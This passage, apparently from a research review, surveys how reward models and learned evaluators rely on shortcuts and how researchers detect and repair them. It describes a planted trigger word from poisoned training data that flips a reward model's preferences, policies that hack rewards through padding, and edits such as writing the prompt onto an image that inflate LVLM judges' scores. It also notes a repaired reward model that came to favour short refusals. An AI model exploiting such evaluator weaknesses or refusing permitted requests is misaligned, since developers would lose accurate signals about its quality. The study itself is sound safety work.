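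A search for patterns in the preference data, like that of Ravuru and Srivastava, could not find a bias of this kind, because it comes from the base model. The researchers found it in the base models by treating the difference between two language models, π₁ and π₂, as an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)],

where β is a positive constant. Taken literally, this formula gives extreme scores to junk tokens that both models consider very unlikely. They therefore weighted each token's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 tokens. "Love" came second to last, just ahead of the Markdown symbol for bold type.

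### Detecting changed preferences from internal features

Rankings of outputs don't reveal which internal features a reward model used. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for such features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations h as a longer list of features z, most of them zero for any given word:

z = max(0, Wh + b).

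It is trained to reconstruct h accurately while using few features. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

The study altered pairs of answers, or their prompts, until the reward model reversed a correct ranking, without changing which answer was better. Some alterations were paraphrases. Others added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. The third kind put a meaningless trigger word in the prompt. It worked only on a model whose developers had planted a shortcut by corrupting 10% of its training examples, so that the word could reverse the model's preferences.

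For each pair, the researchers averaged the features over the words of each answer and took the absolute difference between the averages. They then trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from original ones. The table gives its percentage accuracy on a set of harmless and harmful answers, with ordinary activations for comparison. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Reward model and alteration | Ordinary activations | Sparse features |
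|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B, paraphrase | 50.9 | 94.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B, added phrases | 68.9 | 93.9 |
| Model with planted trigger, trigger word | 54.3 | 92.7 |

The sparse features were clearly more useful to this classifier, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The autoencoder processes each word before averaging, while the ordinary activations are averaged directly, which may discard information. Also, all of the altered pairs and none of the originals reversed the model's ranking, so the classifier might have detected the style of GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, rather than the cause of the reversal. Paraphrased pairs that left the ranking unchanged would be a better comparison.

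Suppressing the features is a stronger test of whether they matter. When the researchers suppressed the features that the trigger word had activated most, the model ranked 95.1% of the triggered pairs correctly again. For paraphrases, the same procedure restored between 26% and 44% of the rankings, depending on the model. The features therefore explain most of the trigger's effect but less than half of the effect of paraphrasing.

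### Testing the methods on planted cues

Michaud and colleagues used hand-made inputs to confirm specific guesses about individual reward functions. These tests didn't measure how often a saliency map of a reward model would miss a shortcut or falsely indicate one. Measuring that would require reward models with planted shortcuts.

In a language reward model, the nearest equivalent of a texture or background cue is the trigger word. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also scores individual words by how much they activate the suspect features, and the trigger consistently stood out in these scores. But the researchers had chosen the features using examples that contained the trigger, so they were not searching for an unknown cue. They give no comparable scores for a normal reward model whose prompt contains the same word, which would be needed to measure false alarms.

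Christian and colleagues ran a small test of their 2026 method by training a Gemma model to favour ten words connected with authority. The weighted log ratio recovered those words better than any other measure they tried. But the model they altered was an ordinary language model, not a reward model trained on preferences.

Researchers could run a fuller test by adding a fixed phrase to the preferred answers in one copy of a preference dataset and leaving another copy unchanged. They could then train several reward models on each copy and check whether they can tell the two groups apart using maps, minimal subsets or sparse features. Christian and colleagues trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on as few as 13,000 comparisons, which suggests that this test is affordable. Both groups would have to start from the same base model, or the test might detect inherited preferences instead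 of the planted phrase.

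## Evaluators that score images

Developers build many image evaluators from the same networks that the texture and background experiments tested. One standard metric uses the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, and several reward models for generated images build on CLIP. If texture and background shortcuts carry over from classifiers to any evaluators, they should carry over to these.

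### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, taken from the layer just before its class scores. The metric treats each set of numbers as a multivariate Gaussian distribution and measures the distance between the two distributions:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

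Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower value is better.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is 1 if a portrait shows a seat belt and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the real portraits and 4% of the generated ones show a seat belt, the distance is 0.06² + (0.300 − 0.196)² = 0.0144. Discarding generated portraits without seat belts until 10% of those left show one would bring the distance to zero, even if the generator draws faces badly.

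Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed something similar for the full metric in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and used Grad-CAM to map which of its regions affected the distance most. For portraits, these regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and the maps highlighted whatever object matched the classifier's top prediction, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. For generated cats, the maps were better centred on the animal, because ImageNet has several classes of cat.

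### A lower distance without better pictures

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tested whether class statistics alone could lower FID. They left the generator, StyleGAN2, unchanged and only selected among its images. In one test, they selected images so that each class was the top prediction as often as it was for the real photographs. In another, they generated 250,000 candidates, adjusted a weight for each to minimise FID directly, and drew 50,000 images according to the weights.

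The table gives the results for portraits. The last three rows use the same formula with features from other networks, so values are comparable only within a row. SwAV is a network trained without labels.

| Features | Random selection | Top classes matched | Weights optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
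| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

Optimising the weights lowered FID by 66%, but the distance based on CLIP fell by only 4%, and the researchers saw no obvious difference between images with large and small weights. They didn't ask people to rate the selected sets, so the pictures may have improved slightly, but hardly enough to explain the drop in FID.

The problem also affects ordinary comparisons between generators. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained using an ImageNet classifier, had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although its faces were visibly more distorted. StyleGAN2 correctly scored better on the CLIP-based distance.

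FID inherits a dependence on ImageNet's classes from its feature network, and it may also inherit a preference for texture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite the texture results as one reason to distrust the features, but none of their experiments separates texture from shape. The portrait maps suggest that pixels outside the face strongly influence FID, though the researchers didn't swap backgrounds to measure the effect.

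### Replacing the feature network

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared such metrics with human judgement. More than 1,000 paid participants decided whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 responses across 41 generators and four datasets. The researchers considered a generator more realistic the more often participants misjudged its images.

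FID correlated strongly with these error rates only on CIFAR-10, the simplest dataset. Diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets. FID still often ranked them below GANs, an older kind of generator trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real.

Distances based on DINOv2, MAE and a large version of CLIP matched human judgments much better. DINOv2 and MAE were trained without labels, but so was SwAV, which did poorly, so training without labels wasn't enough. The networks also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't establish which property matters. The individual correlations are also uncertain because each dataset had only 8 to 13 generators.

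FID depends on both variety and realism, while the participants judged only realism. To test whether this explained the disagreement, Stein and colleagues measured the variety of the images within each class. One GAN, GigaGAN, was further from the real photographs in variety than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID, so variety doesn't explain its better FID.

The heat maps in this study suggest that sensitivity to texture is not necessarily a fault. MAE's maps spread over textures and shapes, while CLIP's concentrated on the main objects, and scores from both networks matched human judgments better than Inception-V3's did. Smeared fur is a defect in a generated cat, so a realism metric should detect it. Texture becomes a shortcut only if the metric scores a five-legged cat as realistic because its fur is convincing.

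Some reward models may have this weakness. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement between image and text, and found that none of them penalised structural artefacts. This could be because the evaluators give surfaces more weight than shape, or because they detect neither very well.

### CLIP as a reward for simulated robots

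CLIP turns an image and a sentence into vectors of equal length, so their similarity can serve as a reward without any human comparisons. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid with

R = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖),

where s is the vector for a picture of the robot and g the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers then watched recordings of the trained robot and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. It learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits.

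Before these experiments, the researchers had made the simulator's colours more realistic and switched from a camera that followed the robot to a fixed one, angled slightly down. They tested both changes on the kneeling task.

| Robot and background | Camera | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36 |
| More realistic | Original | 91 |
| More realistic | Fixed | 100 |

The new appearance raised success by 55 points with the same task and robot body. This is good evidence that CLIP's usefulness as an evaluator depends on surface appearance. Rocamonde and colleagues call this a change of textures, but they recoloured the robot and the background together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of texture from that of colour or background. They also didn't test the fixed camera with the original appearance.

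The appearance stayed the same throughout each training run, so if the original colours had lowered the reward for every pose equally, the best policy would not have changed, at least in episodes of fixed length. The colours more likely made it harder for CLIP to distinguish kneeling from other poses. The researchers suggest that realistic pictures work better because they are closer to CLIP's training data. If so, CLIP was failing on unfamiliar pictures, not using a proxy feature in place of the pose.

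A simpler task, in which a car has to climb a hill, gave a similar result. The researchers could not train a successful agent with the plain graphics, but succeeded after adding realistic textures to the car and the hill.

They also tried to remove irrelevant information from the reward. Let b be the vector for a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and L the line through b and g. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the adjusted reward is

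R = 1 − ½‖α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s. At α = 0 this equals the original reward, and at α = 1 it ignores everything about the picture except its position along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot". Intermediate values generally brought the reward closer to human labels of the pose, especially for smaller CLIP models. Size mattered more, however. Robots trained with the largest of four CLIP models knelt successfully in 100% of attempts, and those trained with the other three in none.

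### Reward models that hardly need the image

Multimodal reward models score a written answer to a question about an image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the image during training, testing or both to see whether such models use it. They built their reward models on InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, and trained them on three preference datasets: VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. The table gives the percentage of pairs of answers ranked correctly when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset.

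| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | With image | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Text only | With image | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| With image | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

The second row shows that a model can almost always identify the preferred answer from the text alone. POVID's rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted, which often added unrequested descriptions. A model can learn to penalise such descriptions without checking the image. Length explains only a little of this, because text-only models remained accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

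The models in the last row had images available in training. Removing these lowered their scores by only 2.8 points on average, so they could rank most pairs without the images. As with the two-cue model, this small drop doesn't prove that the models ignored the images when they had them.

Tests on the other two collections give stronger evidence. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar collections to 68.1% on unfamiliar ones, even when the models were given images. The multimodal models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the unfamiliar pairs that a text-only model ranked incorrectly than on those it ranked correctly. Some of that gap may arise because the pairs it ranked incorrectly are harder for any model, but the size of the gap suggests that the multimodal models depend heavily on text.

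Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the multimodal one and multiplies the multimodal model's loss on each pair by

w = L_text / (L_text + L_multi),

where L_text and L_multi are the two models' losses on that pair. If the multimodal model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.8 and the text-only model gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.19. If the text-only model gives it 0.2, the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text doesn't settle. A mislabelled pair would tend to produce a high loss in both models and so receive a weight near 0.5, which limits the damage from bad labels.

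The reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Choosing answers with an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing them with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

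General vision-language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that access to the image improved their accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another. The judges could detect conflicts between an answer and the image when tested on that ability, but when judging they still tended to favour the more informative answer. ImageNet networks similarly contain shape information that they underuse when classifying.

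### Edits that leave the content unchanged

An image can also bias a judge's score. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to score how well 500 generated pictures matched their prompts, then edited the pictures without changing what they depicted. They report average scores for five judges on five kinds of picture, such as animals and indoor scenes, which gives 25 averages that each edit below could raise.

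| Edit | Averages that rose (of 25) | Largest rise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher brightness | 22 | 15.8 |
| Gamma correction (adjusted midtones) | 23 | 15.4 |
| Black border | 23 | 20.9 |
| The words "Reference Image" | 12 | 36.6 |
| The whole prompt, written on the picture | 25 | 109.6 |

Hwang and colleagues count an edit as successful whenever the average rises, which would happen about half the time by chance. Overall, the words "Reference Image" raised averages no more often than chance would, although they raised every average for one judge, LLaVA-1.5-13B. The other four edits raised scores so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation, but most of the increases were small. A black border raised GPT-4.1's average for animals by 11%, but only from 1.17 to 1.30.

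Brightness is an image-wide cue and a border is a peripheral one, like the blue margins that a classifier used to recognise aeroplanes. Neither is a texture, and a border does not replace the scene behind an object. A prompt written on the image is a different kind of shortcut, because the judge can match its words to the instruction without checking the objects. Instructing the judge to disregard superficial changes hardly helped. For GPT-4.1-mini, the increase caused by a black border fell from 10.4% to 10.1%.

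### Attractive faces and photographic style

Reward models for text-to-image generators learn from people's choices between pictures, and those choices can introduce shortcuts. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used an image-editing network to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 portraits. Attractiveness correlated with the score more than any other attribute did for four of five preference models, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. The fifth, ImageReward, had a correlation of 0.30.

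Many of these models started from CLIP, but attractiveness was not among CLIP's five strongest correlations. The preference for attractive faces therefore seems to come from the human comparisons and not from the base model, unlike the preference for "freedom" or "love" in language reward models. The researchers' survey of 47 people supports this. Participants believed that every face was generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher rankings to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

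A reward model that favours attractive faces may thus be predicting its raters' judgements correctly. This preference becomes a shortcut when developers use the score to measure image quality or agreement with a prompt. Optimising a generator's starting noise for a higher score from HPSv2.1, one of the four models, raised the average attractiveness of faces generated for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale. Another trained network estimated those values, but the example pictures show the same change.

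These edits don't rule out texture as part of the cause. Making a face more attractive may also smooth its skin, and a model could respond to the smoother skin alone. An experimenter could test this by changing the skin's smoothness while keeping the features and proportions fixed.

Artistic style may be another shortcut. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) audited 205 failures of a generator trained partly on a preference reward. The generator repeatedly drifted towards cinematic photorealism when the prompt explicitly requested another style, such as a storybook illustration. The training combined several rewards, so the drift doesn't show which one favoured photorealism. Scoring the same scene in both styles with each reward would show this directly.

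### Conflict images and swapped backgrounds for evaluators

The kneeling experiment comes closest to showing that an evaluator has inherited sensitivity to texture or background, but it changed texture and background together. None of these studies scored cue-conflict images or images with swapped backgrounds.

Results for CLIP as a classifier can't fill this gap, even though the classifier and the reward use the same similarity score. The classifier compares several captions for one image, while the reward is used to compare several images for one caption. The difference matters in the following invented example, where each number is the similarity between an image and a caption.

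| Image | "A waterbird" | "A landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on water | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Landbird on land | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The classifier picks the higher number in each row and labels all four images correctly. A reward for the prompt "a waterbird" uses only the first column, where the landbird on water scores higher than the waterbird on land. An evaluator can therefore have a background shortcut that never causes a classification error. The real CLIP makes more errors on waterbirds photographed on land, so its rewards may well have the same problem, but the error rates don't measure how large it is.

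The cut-out objects from ImageNet-9 would be enough to test directly whether an evaluator relies on backgrounds. For each prompt, an experimenter would compare the evaluator's scores for the right object on an unusual background and the wrong object on the background where the right object usually appears. This is the counterpart of RM-Bench's Hard condition. The experimenter would then repeat the comparison with matching backgrounds. The prompt should name only the object, because the evaluator ought to reward a background that the user requested. People should rate the same pairs, since they may also prefer a duck on a pond to a duck in a car park.

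## Training against a flawed reward model, and repairing it

Unlike most object classifiers, a reward model affects which inputs it receives next, because developers use its scores to train the policy whose answers it grades. If longer answers score slightly higher, the policy learns to write longer answers, and the reward model then grades answers longer than any in its training data.

### How a small preference comes to dominate

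Suppose a reward model computes

reward = quality + 0.2 × length,

and that raising quality by one unit takes a policy as much effort as adding ten units of length. The table shows what the same effort achieves in different ways.

| Change to the policy | Quality | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Better content | 6 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Padding | 5 | 15 | 8.0 |
| Padding that makes the answer worse | 4.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

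For the same effort, padding raises the reward more than improving the content does whenever a unit of quality takes more than five times as much effort to add as a unit of length. Here, this holds even when padding lowers quality, so the reward rises as the answers get worse. The standard penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits the total change, but it doesn't penalize padding more than improvements in content.

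An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect this fault. If quality and length vary independently between two test answers, with normal distributions of equal spread, the reward model picks the better answer with probability

1 − arctan(0.2)/π = 0.937.

The reward model's few test errors are mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. The two answers in a test pair typically differ in length by about one unit, while the policy adds ten. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, but the policy responds to how much higher it scores. If the preferred answers in the test set tend to be longer, as they were in training, the shortcut of favoring longer answers raises accuracy.

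### What happened to the trained policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models that had very low error on held-out preferences, yet policies trained on them performed poorly by the true reward. Optimisation drove the policies into states that were unlike those in the preference data and had a high learned reward but a low true reward. Irrelevant features that correlated with the preferences made this worse, as did noisy preferences and missing information about the state.

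The best-known evidence for language models is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which found that reinforcement learning increased the reward largely by making answers longer. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting policy that ordinary reward models had achieved. A better score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model recognises good content, although the longer answers were not necessarily all worse, since some readers may want more detail.

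*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites Singhal and colleagues' finding that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. The reward models learned a strong correlation between length and score from this fairly small imbalance. Always picking the longer answer would match people's choices up to 63% of the time, not far below the roughly 70% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models on different data.

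Newer evaluators have related problems. In image experiments, Li and colleagues found that optimising for a higher score produced worse answers, and Mannering and colleagues found that it produced faces that contradicted the prompt. Neither study repeats the length-only experiment on a recent language model, so they don't show how much of a current model's improvement comes from length.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation. A reward model compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness and safety, into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. A policy then moves towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. They argue that automatic checks of maths answers or computer code have a similar weakness, because a check of the final result can't distinguish sound reasoning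 from a guess with invented steps. This account is plausible, but it doesn't predict when a particular flaw will matter. In Michaud and colleagues' grid world, a reward network with the wrong rule still trained a good policy.

### Reducing the weight of unstable pairs

If a reward model has learned a style shortcut, a repair aimed at style should help most on RM-Bench's Hard condition, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Repairing the model therefore also tests whether the diagnosis was right.

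*DynaCF*, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, changes how much each pair of answers contributes to training. Before training, a program rewrites the preferred answers by fixed rules to neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while preserving the content. During training, it compares the reward model's lead for the original preferred answer with its lead for each rewrite. The sensitivity of a pair is

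s = average change in the lead + μ × (share of rewrites that reverse the preference),

where μ sets the penalty for a reversal. The pair's usual loss is then multiplied by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

For example, if neutralising the style cuts a pair's lead from 1.5 to 1.1, s is 0.4 and the pair's weight is 0.6. A pair whose lead doesn't change keeps its full weight.

This raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0% on Hard. Its accuracy on Easy, where the right answer is the more elaborate one, stayed at about 91%. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on Hard rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 63.5% to 66.1% for the smaller model but only from 67.9% to 68.0% for the larger one.

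When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, accuracy on Hard fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and updating them more often gave steadily better results. This supports the claim that the harm from a skewed pair depends on what the model has learned from it so far, and isn't inherent in the pair.

The weights may also simply limit the reward model's overconfidence. A reward model's leads tend to grow as it becomes more confident, so a rewrite can change them by more points even if the model's relative dependence on style stays the same. Weights based only on the size of the lead would be a useful comparison.

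### Removing formatting features inside the model

*SteerRM* (March 2026) leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini for 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They ran both versions through the reward model and used a sparse autoencoder to express its internal activations as a list of features. For each feature, they calculated how much more active it was on the formatted version, and scored it by

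score = average difference / (variance of the difference + ε),

after scaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. This favours features that respond to formatting both strongly and consistently. They set the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the model graded an answer, and converted the edited list back into activations.

Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy. Accuracy on Normal, where the styles match, changed by about one point. The same procedure, applied to politeness, raised Skywork's accuracy on answers with added polite phrases from 61.0% to 66.0%.

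Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a cruder edit that subtracts the average difference between the activations for formatted and plain answers. On Skywork, the cruder edit raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, a much larger gain than SteerRM's. But Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and Normal accuracy from 74.9% to 54.0%. The edited model was strongly biased towards plain answers and could hardly recognise correct answers. A gain on Hard alone is therefore poor evidence of a successful repair.

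The formatting features are at least partly shared between models. Applying the features found in Skywork to five other models built on Llama 3.1 also raised their Hard accuracy. For Tulu, however, applying them lowered Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%, so this evidently removed something that Tulu used to judge content.

SteerRM also changes rewards in a way that doesn't depend on formatting, because its autoencoder can't reproduce activations exactly. In the edited layers, this error alone changed a reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. Running the autoencoder without removing any features would show how much of the change in accuracy comes from this error.

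### Reweighting the preference data

Patterning (September 2026) estimates how each training pair affects the reward model's performance on a benchmark, then retrains the model with new weights for the pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs. They then made many slightly altered copies by adding noise to its weights while keeping it close to the trained solution. Across these copies, they recorded the loss ℓⱼ on each training pair j and the loss φᵢ on each RM-Bench condition i. The estimated effect, which they call a susceptibility, is

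χᵢⱼ = −Cov(φᵢ, ℓⱼ − L),

where L is the average training loss. If copies that do well on a pair also tend to do well on Hard, χ is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The researchers next chose a target dμ, the change they wanted in each loss, and calculated

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ.

Here ρⱼ is the new weight of pair j, α sets the strength, and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix χ. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest change in the weights expected to produce the target. The researchers' main target was (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, so they were deliberately aiming for worse performance on Easy. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight was negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

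Averaged over five training runs, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal accuracy fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the target and to test the repair, so these figures don't show how well the repair generalises. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, but that isn't an independent test either, because the researchers had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target.

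The weights also worked for other models without being recalculated. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Models of different sizes in one family therefore seem to learn the shortcut from the same pairs, but the effect is weaker outside the family. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the estimates, which took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs for the 9B model.

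### Whether the shortcut was removed or offset

A shortcut is removed if changing only an answer's style no longer changes its score. If training instead adds a length penalty that cancels the old preference for length on average, the shortcut is only offset, and some answers still get too much credit for length while others get too little.

A model that ignored style would score about the same in all three conditions, here about 70%, so the drop on Easy is not itself a sign of damage. Easy fell most of the way to that level, while Hard rose only halfway. But these averages combine very different results. The table uses the simple model from the earlier discussion of RM-Bench, in which b is the advantage of the more elaborate style. A negative b favors the plainer style.

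| Type of prompt | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | b before | b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 | 1.55 | −0.01 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 | 1.68 | 0.92 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 0.63 | −1.83 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 | 1.08 | −1.01 |

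For chat, the average effect of style disappeared and Normal accuracy didn't suffer, which is consistent with the style preference having been removed. For code, nothing changed. For both kinds of safety prompt, the preference reversed, as one would expect from too large an offset. The drop in Normal accuracy on harmless requests is real damage, because style gives no advantage on Normal.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had swapped labels, so the model learned that refusing was better. When they reset these weights to 1, Easy accuracy on harmless requests recovered from 52.2% to 83.0%, and overall Hard accuracy stayed at about 57%. The explanation is therefore largely right, but the model still did better on harmless requests when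 the correct answer was the plainer one (92.8% on Hard).

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a simple length penalty would have done as well. In a single run, weights based only on length raised Hard from 42.0% to 72.0% but lowered Easy from 87.6% to 46.3%. In a comparable run, patterning reached 54.3% on Hard and 74.0% on Easy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the control's weights changed with length about 19 times as steeply as the trend in patterning's weights (1/0.228², where −0.228 is the correlation between patterning's weights and the difference in length). They acknowledge that a milder penalty might give a better balance, so the test doesn't rule out that a moderate one would do about as well as patterning.

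Setting a separate target for each type of prompt avoided most of the damage on harmless requests. It raised the Hard score by 10.2 points and lowered the Easy score by 5.6, but also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

The next table compares the repairs. A good repair lowers b without lowering m, the advantage of the right answer.

| Repair and reward model | Normal (%) | m | b |
|---|---|---|---|
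| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 74.4 → 78.2 | 1.00 → 1.16 | 1.35 → 1.16 |
| SteerRM, Skywork 8B | 74.9 → 74.1 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 1.09 → 0.69 |
| Cruder subtraction, Skywork 8B | 74.9 → 54.0 | 0.99 → 0.07 | 1.09 → −1.41 |
| Patterning, main target, Gemma 2 9B | 70.6 → 69.1 | 0.82 → 0.65 | 1.13 → 0.38 |
| Patterning, finer target, Gemma 2 9B | 70.6 → 71.2 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 1.13 → 0.71 |

SteerRM and patterning mostly reduce the influence of style, while about half of DynaCF's improvement comes from recognising right answers better. None of the three methods eliminates the preference for style without causing other problems. In vision, training on repainted photographs similarly changed which cue networks followed when cues conflicted, but did not reliably make the networks more robust.

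Better data can have a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues list published scores for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models whose developers selected tens of millions of preference pairs with human and AI help. The best Llama-based model in the series, with 8 billion parameters, scored 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. That gives m = 3.19 and b = 0.52, so the model still has some preference for style, but correctness almost always outweighs it. These scores are strong evidence that reward models of this size need not prefer style to correctness. They don't show whether correctness would still outweigh style after a policy had been trained to exploit the remaining preference.

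### Repairs tested by training a policy

The evidence for DynaCF, SteerRM and patterning consists of accuracy on fixed benchmarks. Liu and colleagues say they haven't tested DynaCF in interactive training, and Wang and colleagues leave policies to future work. On harmless requests, the patterned model from the main target was hardly better than chance at choosing a full answer over a concise refusal, so a policy trained on its scores might develop a new problem, refusing such requests.

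Ye and colleagues did test policies. Their method, PRISM, measures several style features Φⱼ of each answer, such as length and flattery, and trains the reward model with

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²,

where y₁ is the preferred answer. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar style and close to 0 when they differ. The first term therefore demands a larger lead when style can't explain the preference, and the second penalises any correlation between style and reward. One doubtful choice is that the features also include helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, which a reward model is supposed to reward.

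They used the repaired model with Gemma 9B policies to choose the best of eight answers and to label answers for further training. They report that it led to higher win rates against GPT-4 than three other reward models, including a standard one, and to answers of moderate length. One of their measures adjusts the win rate for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the result. But a language model judges the wins, and it may share other biases with the reward model. Choosing among eight answers is also a mild form of optimisation, because it can only select from what the policy already writes.

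PRISM's benchmark results would not have predicted this success. It scored 90.6% on Easy and only 46.9% on Hard, almost the same as the unrepaired Skywork model. Yet Ye and colleagues found almost no correlation between its scores and length across RM-Bench. These findings are compatible because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. If prompts with long answers receive lower scores, the correlation can be close to zero even though the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

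Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used stronger optimisation, training policies with reinforcement learning on dialogue and maths. Their method splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training alters the representation to make it fail. This pushes information that predicts preferences into the part that determines the reward and should leave length and flattery in the other, though nothing in the procedure guarantees it. They report consistent improvements over other reward models on both tasks. The maths result is more convincing because the final answers can be checked without another learned evaluator.
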